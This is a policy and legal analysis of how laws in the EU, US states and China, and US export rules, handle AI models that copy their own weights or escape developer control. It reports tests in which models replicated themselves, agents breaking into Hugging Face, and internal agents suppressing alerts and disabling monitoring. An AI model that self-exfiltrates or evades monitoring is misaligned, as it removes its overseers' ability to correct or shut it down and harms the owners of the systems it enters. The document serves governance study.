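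A ban on the ability to self-replicate is meant to apply before any harm occurs, but it may be too late for that. The Beijing scientists wanted reliable tests in place before there was a real risk of a system crossing the line. In December 2024 the Fudan University paper *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* reported that two models already had. Critics thought that test too easy, but Qwen models tested by Palisade have since broken into other machines and copied themselves there. Anyone can download those models, so no authority could recall the files, and a ban on deploying systems "capable of replicating" would put every user of them in breach. Such a ban would also be awkward for Z.ai, which signed the Global Call and releases open-weight models.

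A rule could set a higher threshold and forbid only the ability to replicate at full scale on the internet. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the call's two lead organisers, has argued that replication is possible in principle but that current systems are not capable enough to do it at that scale. However, nobody could safely test for this ability, because a realistic test would mean releasing a self-copying agent onto the internet. Regulators would have to extrapolate from tests on closed networks, and experts already disagree about what those results mean.

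Tests are also much better at showing that a model can replicate than that it can't. GPT-5 failed in all 47 of the Palisade attempts that it did not refuse. That result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%, and a worm that keeps trying can spread even if few of its attempts succeed. A model that has passed its test can also do better later with a better harness.

Russell's demand for proof would remove this uncertainty if anyone could meet it. But in the same statement, Russell called the internal workings of large language models a mystery, so enforcing the requirement literally would keep every current frontier model off the market. He considered it a benefit that such rules would force developers to do more research on predictable systems. The 2025 article calls formal proof the gold standard but would accept a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence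 that a system is safe for a particular use.

The phrase "able to copy … without explicit human approval" is also ambiguous. The ban could require that a model lack the skill, or only that something prevent the model from using it. Claude and GPT models cannot reach their own weights in normal use, so they could satisfy the second reading as long as their developers' security holds. An open-weight model with the skill could not, because anyone who downloads it can remove the restrictions. Under that reading, the ban amounts to a security standard for closed models and a ban on releasing open-weight models that have the skill. This policy is coherent, but its supporters should defend it in those terms.

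### A wording that could be enforced

A ban must place the duty on a person or company, because a court cannot fine a model. The Asilomar principle does not say who bears the duty. The Beijing scientists put the burden of proof on developers and wanted governments to register the most powerful models. Russell's group spread responsibility across developers, deployers and users, which makes it easier for each to blame the others. For open-source systems, Russell had earlier proposed that every copy register itself and contain code that lets a regulator shut it down. But a weight file is only a list of numbers, so the code would have to be in the software that loads it, and anyone can replace that software. The idea could work only if the chips blocked unregistered models.

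The most enforceable ban would prohibit the act of unauthorised copying and make whoever operates the model responsible for preventing it. The operator of a frontier model would have to keep its weights, and any file derived from them, on machines listed in a written authorisation, which would also limit the number of running instances. An unlisted copy would break the rule whether an employee, a backup program or the model made it. An inspector would not have to prove that the model acted autonomously, which would often be the hardest thing to establish. Of the existing texts, the World Economic Forum wording would come closest if it added the IDAIS requirement of explicit approval but not the IDAIS requirement of assistance.

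Tests of replication ability would still be useful as a trigger for stricter security, but not as grounds for a ban. Regulators can accept an uncertain test result when the consequence is a better-guarded data centre. None of this would do much about open-weight models already in circulation. Their users have no authorisation for an inspector to check, so governments would have to rely mainly on laws against breaking into computers.

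## Duties, licences and liability in national and EU law

By December 2026 the European Union and three US states had enacted laws on frontier models that might escape their developers' control. These laws require developers to assess the risk, protect the weights and report certain incidents, but none forbids a model outright to copy itself. The state laws mostly count an escape as an incident only if it hurts someone. Older law on hacking, negligence and public nuisance fills part of the gap, but legislators and judges developed it for harm that people cause.

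### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The AI Act's heaviest duties fall on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations is in this class. Recital 110 lists self-replication as a source of systemic risk, though recitals guide interpretation and are not legally binding. According to the European Commission's text, the seriousness of the risk also depends on a model's autonomy, its access to tools and the way it reaches users. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, secure the models and the machines that hold them, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, a department of the Commission.

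Article 55 is short, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice with the details, which the Commission published in July 2025. Providers can sign the Code or show that they comply in another way (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Signatories must assess four specified risks, including loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The Code lists self-replication as one way this could happen. A signatory that finds the risk unacceptable must correct the problem before going ahead, for instance by restricting use or withdrawing the model.

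The Code treats a model as a possible insider threat, alongside dishonest employees. Signatories must guard against exfiltration by the model itself and keep an internal register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights. This register is the closest current rules come to the list of authorised machines that an enforceable ban on copying would need. However, the protections lapse once the developer publishes the weights or retires the model. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so the Commission has to judge it by the general wording of Article 55.

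The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, require access to a model, order a recall, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A recall would not remove a copy on a machine the provider can't reach.

The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. This gap matters because the models in the July break-in at Hugging Face included experimental ones. Signatories to the Code are expected to manage risks throughout development, but a provider could argue that the Commission had no legal power over a model that escaped before it went on the market.

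### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses California's threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both laws reserve their heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they secure unreleased weights. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally. These summaries are relevant to self-replication because agents working inside a company are the closest to its weights. Neither law requires a licence or limits the number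 of copies of a model.

Both laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident", and whether an escaped copy counts depends on the definition. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, the term covers exfiltration of weights that "results in death or bodily injury", loss of control that kills or injures someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The only kind of incident that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The developer must report this if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

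The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. It lists a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as one of the routes to catastrophe, but does not make evasion itself reportable.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 listed "escape of the model weights" among the incidents that developers had to report. They had to report an escape even if nobody was injured, provided it was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. After negotiations between Hochul and the legislature, the final text of March 2026 adopted California's definition and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The shared definition spares companies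 from working with two, but it removes a warning that would have reached the state before anyone was hurt.

Illinois's SB 315, the third state law, uses the same definition. The Hugging Face break-in showed how much that definition leaves out. LawAI, a legal research institute, considered whether the three laws would have required the incident to be reported and found the answer "far from clear". A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that the law does not aim to cover all of AI companies' cybersecurity incidents.

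The public learned the details from OpenAI and from outside investigators the company let in. Mission Local reports that those investigators agreed not to examine whether OpenAI had acted properly on what it knew. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

### China

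China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, warns that AI might one day acquire outside resources, replicate itself and seek power, but the Framework is non-binding guidance. The Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, are binding, but they deal mainly with content, training data and users' rights. They also exempt organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they would not apply to an unreleased model that escaped from a laboratory.

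China's general cybersecurity rules require much faster incident reporting than the Western AI laws do. Since November 2025, network operators have had four hours to report a "relatively major" incident. The thresholds depend on factors such as how many people lose service or data and how much money the incident costs. A model that copied itself quietly would probably stay below all of them.

### Computer-misuse law and the Morris worm

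The leading American case on self-copying software is *United States v. Morris*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1991. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto the internet in November 1988 to demonstrate weaknesses in the internet's security. He meant it to spread without disrupting anything. The worm checked whether each machine already held a copy, but Morris feared that administrators would program their machines to report a copy falsely, so he made the worm install itself anyway every seventh time a machine reported one. That was far too often, and machines across the country filled up with copies and crashed. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

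The court held that, under the statute of the time, prosecutors had to prove that Morris intended to enter the computers without authorisation, but did not have to prove that he intended the damage. It also rejected his claim that he had merely exceeded his access as a student, because he had exploited flaws in programs and designed the worm to reach machines where he had no account. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

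This reasoning fits a person who launches a self-copying agent and then loses control of it. That person intended the break-ins, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes intentional unauthorised access even when the damage is accidental. The reasoning fits badly when an agent copies itself while doing another job. Morris wanted his worm to enter other people's machines, but engineers who give an agent a coding task may not want it to do that. To convict a company, prosecutors normally have to show that an employee had the guilty state of mind. If staff had ignored repeated warnings, prosecutors might call them reckless, but recklessness is enough under the Act only for the damage, and the access must still be intentional. The Budapest Convention, the main treaty on computer crime, also limits its offence of illegal access to intentional acts.

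An agent that rents a server has not broken into it, and even taking the weights may not count as hacking if engineers had given the agent access to them for its normal work. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person who misuses information they are entitled to obtain does not exceed authorised access. Other crimes might apply, such as fraud if the agent paid with a stolen card, but they raise the same difficulty about whose intent counts.

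### Negligence, nuisance and California's suit

A negligence claim does not depend on the model's intent. The claimant has to show that the company owed a duty of care, breached it and caused foreseeable damage. Hugging Face could cite the cost of investigating and repairing a break-in as damage, but a server owner who received full rent would have no loss to claim for.

California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November 2026. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not negligence or SB 53. A public nuisance interferes with a right that a whole community shares, and the state can ask a court to stop it without proving a loss of its own. The unfair competition claim rests largely on what OpenAI told people about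 its safety, which California calls misleading.

The complaint relies on a foreseeability argument similar to one in a negligence claim, though it is not framed as negligence. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, and that the attack was therefore "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI had told the Attorney General's office of more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

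Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singles out one company over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. If every major laboratory has identified it, none can easily call the next escape unforeseeable. Nor can they easily call self-replication unforeseeable, now that several teams have published successful tests. Reasonable care is harder to define. According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, METR has testified to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on prompts to restrain them. A court could accept that as normal practice or treat it as a failing of the whole industry.

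The nuisance claim is uncertain too. A California appeals court used nuisance law in 2017 to make former sellers of lead paint pay for making homes safe, but Oklahoma's supreme court refused in 2021 to extend it to an opioid maker. The money at stake may be small for a company of OpenAI's size. California wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, so if a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would come to $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted each misled customer instead. California is also asking for any profits from the alleged violations and for an order to change OpenAI's practices. The order could matter most, because it could impose testing and containment rules that are not in SB 53.

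Florida had already sued OpenAI earlier in 2026 on ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. The case concerns alleged harm to ChatGPT users, including a teenager's death (ABA Journal, *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*), and negligence is easier to argue when people have been injured.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone who suffers injury or property damage from a defective program will not have to prove that the maker was careless. A claim under the directive still requires damage, so nobody could bring one over an AI copy that caused none.

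### A worked case: an escaped copy that harms nobody

Suppose a large Californian developer sells a closed frontier model in Europe and also uses it to manage some of the company's computers. The model uses a company account to rent a server in Brazil, copies its weights there and starts a second instance. An engineer discovers the copy on a Monday and shuts it down. Nobody has lost money or data.

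| Law | Must the developer report it? | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, if the developer signed the Code | Yes, as self-exfiltration | AI Office | Saturday, five days after learning of it |
| EU AI Act, if it did not sign | Unclear, since the Act defines a serious incident by its harm | AI Office | "without undue delay" |
| California's SB 53 | Only if the model deceived the developer and showed a materially increased catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
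| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | On the same condition as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it was a critical safety incident |
| New York's 2025 text, since replaced | Yes, if the escape was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm | Attorney General and the state's homeland security division | 72 hours |

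In California, whether a developer must report that its model copied itself depends on how the model made the copy. If the model disguised the transfer as a routine backup or switched off an alarm, the developer would have to consider whether this deception showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. If the model used the access it already had, without deception, the developer need not report. A company with weak monitoring is therefore less likely to have to report, because its model has less need for deception to make a copy. The developer also makes the first judgement about the level of risk, and it has an interest in finding the risk low. Illinois uses the same definition, so the same question would arise there.

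Even if the engineer couldn't shut the copy down, the event would fall outside most of California's definition because no one was injured. The text on Counsel Stack requires disclosure within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police, but only when something that already qualifies as a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Code calls for updates at least every four weeks until the provider resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. In New York, a developer that learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to.

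None of these laws requires the developer to notify the Brazilian government or the server's owner. The owner has no duty to report either.

Failing to report could cost a large developer up to $1 million per violation in California, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the penalties apply only to large ones. California could also penalise the developer in this example if it did not operate controls it had promised in its published framework. That may be the state's best route because it doesn't require injury or deception.

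The answer is different if a small business is running one of the open-weight Qwen models that copied themselves in Palisade's tests. The business hasn't trained a frontier model, so it isn't a frontier developer and doesn't have to report. The model is also below the state laws' threshold of 10²⁶ training calculations. A common rule of thumb estimates training calculations as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens in the training data. By that rule, a model with 27 billion weights would need more than 600 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Alibaba trained its earlier Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion. The state laws therefore don't cover the models that have been seen to replicate, although those models are much weaker than the frontier models legislators had in mind.

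### Bills before Congress

One federal bill, S. 2938, mentions self-replication by name. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025 to set up a testing programme for advanced AI. The text on congress.wiki lists "self-replication capabilities" among the behaviours that a later report to Congress would have to cover, but the bill wouldn't ban them. In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require the largest developers to be able to shut their systems down. It would also require them to report incidents and preserve forensic records, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Those records would help investigators find out where a copy had gone.

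Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would go further. Khanna gave CNBC a summary in late September, but Stan noted that The Next Web had not seen the bill. According to the summary, a new federal agency would license the training and deployment of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report directly to the agency, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. The agency would also set standards for kill switches, test environments and controls to stop models escaping onto the internet. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model.

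Unlike reporting laws, a licence could set in advance where a model's weights may be kept and how many instances may run. The summary includes no such limits for Khanna's licences. A permit to publish or export weights is different from a licence to train or deploy a model, and it raises separate questions about trade and free speech. The main risk of licensing is that the agency would shield the few companies able to afford its procedures from competition. It would also have little power over foreign developers whose open-weight models Americans can already download.

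Khanna would impose criminal penalties on employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment. Because the offence would cover human acts, it avoids most of the difficulty over intent in computer-misuse law. But it would need an exception for testers, who switch safeguards off to find out what a model can do. It would also miss cases in which no employee interferes with the controls. According to Boone, California's complaint refers to an October report in which OpenAI said that its internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

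Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took a broader approach in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They announced it as "forthcoming legislation" on 3 September (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*) and unveiled it on 23 September (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It became S. 5493 in the Senate. The sponsors' summary (Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*) describes a permanent ban on AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules in place. Individuals who break the bans could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies the "corporate death penalty". The summary doesn't mention copying,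 though the agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of abilities such as resisting shutdown.

Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that the bill would outlaw systems for what they could do. It would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits. These include the capacity to automate AI research and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can do both, so the bill would appear to ban existing frontier models. Sanders and Casar may not see that as a flaw, since they want a pause anyway. But because the bill covers possession, the ban would also apply to anyone with a downloaded copy of an open-weight model that has one of these traits, a much larger group than the companies they criticise.

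Schlangen also objects that the penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. There is a good case for including recklessness when copies escape, because the penalties would then apply to managers who knew that their agents kept getting out and carried on regardless. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would probably not reach those managers. But twenty years in prison is hard to justify for a reckless act that harmed nobody, and such a severe threat could make staff less willing to report an escape.

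In an interview released in November, Casar said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement should be a priority for the new Congress. Such a bill would not cover self-replication. Schlangen points out that the existing bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it. Any bill that the present Congress does not pass will lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027.

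### The federal effort to override state law

Some members of Congress want to replace state AI laws with a single national one. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call, it would override state laws on AI development for three years. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the override could cover the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Days before the draft's release, President Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

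In July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced part of the package as the FRONTIER Act, which would create a national framework for frontier models (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's, using the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion and also including a model that evades its developer's control (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

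There is a reasonable case for national rules. Fifty separate state definitions are poorly suited to a model that copies itself across borders, and a federal agency would have better access to intelligence and to foreign governments than a state emergency office. But if Congress overrode the state laws before creating an equivalent duty to report, a developer that had signed the EU's Code would have to report an escaped copy to the EU within five days, but would have no specific duty under AI law to tell any American authority. Suits like California's rest on general consumer and nuisance law, so whether they survived would depend on how broadly Congress defined the state laws on AI development that it was overriding.

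## Limits on releasing and exporting model weights

Export controls and release rules deal with the copies that developers give to other people. From January 2025 to November 2026, a US regulation required a licence to export the most advanced closed weights, but the government never enforced it. The regulation exempted open-weight models, which remain the largest gap in any system for controlling copies.

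### The export rule of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports with military uses, issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in the last days of the Biden administration. The bureau feared that advanced models would help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction and support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also introduced export controls on the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ calculations or more, roughly the threshold California later chose for SB 53.

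The law firm WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) describes two exemptions for closed models above that threshold. The first covered a model built on published weights, if the extra training took no more than 10²⁵ calculations or 10% of the training, whichever was higher. The second covered any model trained with less computing than some open-weight model. The threshold would therefore have risen whenever someone released an open model trained with more computing, which makes sense if the aim is to control only what foreigners can't already download. But computing is a rough guide to ability, and an efficiently trained open model could have matched a controlled one without lifting the restriction. When the rule came out, the bureau believed that no existing model met the rule's criteria.

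The table shows how the rule would have treated a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ calculations, assuming no open-weight model had used more.

| What the developer does with the weights | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Sends them to a Japanese company in Japan | No licence, but certification and reports |
| Sends them to a Japanese company's branch in Brazil | No licence if the storage site meets set conditions |
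| Sends them to a Brazilian company | Licence needed, with a presumption of refusal |
| Sends them to a Chinese company's branch in Japan | Licence needed, with a presumption of refusal |
| Publishes them for anyone to download | Outside the rule |

The last row looks odd because a developer needed permission to send the file to one company in Brazil but could have published it worldwide without permission. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares this approach to restricting access to a factory while the blueprints are online. If anything, the comparison understates the problem, because published weights are the finished product. In practice, though, few companies would give away a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars just to avoid applying for permission.

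The rule also covered weights that foreign companies had trained on chips made with US technology, which include nearly all leading chips. The bureau warned cloud providers that they could be liable if a customer trained a controlled model on their machines and then exported it without a licence. WilmerHale noted that this kind of liability does not depend on intent.

If a model had copied itself to a rented server in Brazil, the government could have treated the transfer as an unlicensed export and sought a civil penalty without proving intent, which computer-misuse law requires. It would still have had to persuade a court that a transfer by the model was an export by the company.

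### Withdrawal and replacement

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the bureau announced that it was rescinding the rule, calling it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" (quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*). Nvidia had opposed the rule from the start, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), and some American allies had protested too. The bureau said it objected to the rule as a whole, and the rescission included the control on weights.

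The GAO, Congress's auditing office, found that the announcement had only begun a rescission and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) described the same position in mid-2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally ended the rule on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) confirms that the new rule deletes the category for model weights.

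The replacement controls chips. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. They also need one to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, unless the chips are for an American-owned company.

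"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. About 760 of Nvidia's H100s reach that threshold. Palisade ran its largest Qwen model on two H100s, so a customer could run about 380 copies without exceeding it. The rule makes it harder to train a frontier model on rented chips, but it was not designed to stop anyone from running a copied one.

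The Trump administration's unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models may also limit the sharing of weights. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes it as a de facto licensing system and asks whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. China has also reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models, according to two US House committee chairs.

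### What governments can still control after an open release

A government that ordered the recall of an open-weight model would have no list of the people who hold it, and anyone with the file can alter, rename and share it. By 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, many of them derived from others. Governments therefore have the most control when a developer is deciding whether to release a model.

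American policy makes little use of that point. The voluntary federal review of new frontier models exempts open-weight ones, although officials told companies in August that they were considering a change (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). The framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to the news site Forkast. The NTIA, the telecommunications agency that reviewed open weights in 2024, had earlier proposed testing the best closed models to predict what open ones will later be able to do. This would help regulators prepare, but only while open models lag behind closed ones.

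After release, the remaining controls apply to intermediaries. A hosting site can take down a file, but other sites can host it. A cloud provider can refuse to run a banned model if it can recognise an altered and renamed version among its customers' files. Small models don't need a cloud provider, since compressed versions run on ordinary computers. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control at publication but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious chokepoint, and government purchasing is another because contractors risk losing government business.

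### American companies and Chinese weights

The Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a report on 20 November about American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They had spent seven months collecting documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

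Airbnb uses servers in the United States to run customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, the family that copied itself in Palisade's tests. One version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had signed a contract with a Chinese developer or paid one. Running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk that user data will go directly to China, as the committees acknowledged. But it also leaves no invoices or customer lists that a regulator could use to work out who has a copy.

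The chairs compare Chinese models to Huawei equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairs say the models are a worse problem because an altered and renamed model is much harder to trace than a radio on a mast. That is true, but software is usually easier to replace once found. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system would take six months. That is slow, but rebuilding a phone network is a much bigger job.

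The chairs recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). Such a ban would work only if contractors had to disclose which model their software descends from, because a list of forbidden names would miss renamed versions. The chairs also want a national effort to build American models that companies can download and adapt. This would reduce dependence on China, their main concern, but increase the number of capable models that nobody can recall.

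Existing sanctions don't stop Americans from downloading a sanctioned company's model weights. Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, but the list only restricts what Americans may export to a company.

### Whether weights are speech

Any American law against publishing weights would face a challenge under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run models but not the weights. People write algorithms in programming languages, discuss them and teach them, whereas they don't discuss a model's trillions of weights individually, and the weights' function is to instruct a machine. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, drew much the same distinction.

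Mark and Scher rely heavily on *Bernstein v. US Department of State*. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but export rules required a licence. A federal appeals court ruled in his favour in 1999 because programmers use source code, the form in which people write software, to exchange ideas. Mark and Scher liken weights to object code, the version that machines read, and say the court declined to protect it, but the judges left the status of object code undecided. The court later withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place.

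Two later appeals cases are more useful. *Junger v. Daley* (2000) held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that courts should also consider what the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the court accepted that code can be speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. A court could likewise accept that weights are partly expressive and still allow a rule aimed at what they do.

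The fact that nobody can read model weights is not a strong reason to deny them First Amendment protection. Nobody reads the numbers in a digital music file either, and the First Amendment protects music. Researchers also publish weights so that others can study them, which is a form of scientific communication. A better argument for treating weights differently from music is that a music file plays back what a musician chose to express, while a model answers whatever its users ask and can also operate a computer.

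Some lawyers would protect models much more strongly. One article in Lawfare argues that language models are "pure speech", so the government could restrict them only for a compelling reason and by the narrowest means. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues for protecting models' outputs because Americans have a right to receive information and because companies make editorial choices when they select training data and design guardrails. These arguments work better against limits on models' outputs than against limits on where the weights may be sent. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* points out that ChatGPT can name Paul as the best Beatle when nobody at OpenAI agrees, so its answer is hard to see as a message from any person. The article still allows that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional. A ban on releasing models with particular political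 opinions would be an obvious candidate.

A licensing requirement for publishing weights might survive in court even if weights are speech. The Supreme Court has allowed licensing of films if officials decide quickly, go to court themselves to justify a refusal, and get a prompt ruling. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme for weights, since nobody knows how the courts will rule. That seems sensible, because the protections would be a small burden compared with losing the whole scheme. Mark and Scher add that an agency would need new legislation from Congress, because courts no longer let agencies read major powers into old laws. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) also concludes that recent Supreme Court rulings leave little room to regulate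 open-weight models.

Free speech is much less of an obstacle to a rule against copying closed weights without authorisation. A company that keeps its weights secret is not trying to publish them, and no court has recognised a right to speak for the model itself.

### The case for openness

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open weights may push their use into places where it is harder to see. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those have the specialised chips that AI needs. Elsewhere, a government that wants AI under its own control can rarely train a model, but it can download a small one and adapt it. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, expects people without this option to turn to unofficial copies, foreign cloud services or suppliers outside Western regulation.

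The evidence for this shift is indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Gomes also cites a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using forbidden AI tools, but this mostly concerns employees using chatbots. The prediction is still plausible, because a file is far easier to smuggle than chips.

Gomes also argues that closed models share the weakness critics see in open ones. Researchers undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than $0.20. But OpenAI could block such fine-tuning and suspend the customer, while a developer can do neither once someone has downloaded the model. Gomes would rather build safeguards into chips to verify what they are running and limit unapproved work. Chips already in use lack these features,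 so the plan would take years to have much effect.

Another defence of openness is that governments are blaming it for other people's misconduct. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) notes that recent American sanctions responded to fraudulent accounts and smuggled chips, not to the release of weights. It also disputes a claim by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, that open weights discourage investment in frontier models. Both OpenAI and the companies that build products on free models have an interest in that question.

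The hardest objection for supporters of copying rules is that securing one model's weights achieves little if anyone can download an equivalent. Open-weight models are catching up with closed ones in some areas. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee says a few thousand dollars of computing is enough to remove such a model's safeguards. A rule on closed weights delays misuse by a few months, which can be valuable if defenders use the time to repair software, but is too short to justify a burdensome rule.

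The objection is weaker when the concern is loss of control. If a closed model copies itself out of a laboratory, the danger comes from what that copy does next, and having a similar model on Hugging Face does not make it safer. The escaped model may also be unreleased and have no public equivalent. A copying rule would therefore be worth having for the strongest unreleased models even if governments gave up on controlling the rest.

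### What nuclear suppliers control

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines exempt information in the public domain, much as the January 2025 rule exempted published weights. Exporting countries formed the group after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Its members agree on lists of material, equipment and technology that they will export only under conditions, which usually include IAEA safeguards in the receiving country. Each government enforces the lists through its own licences.

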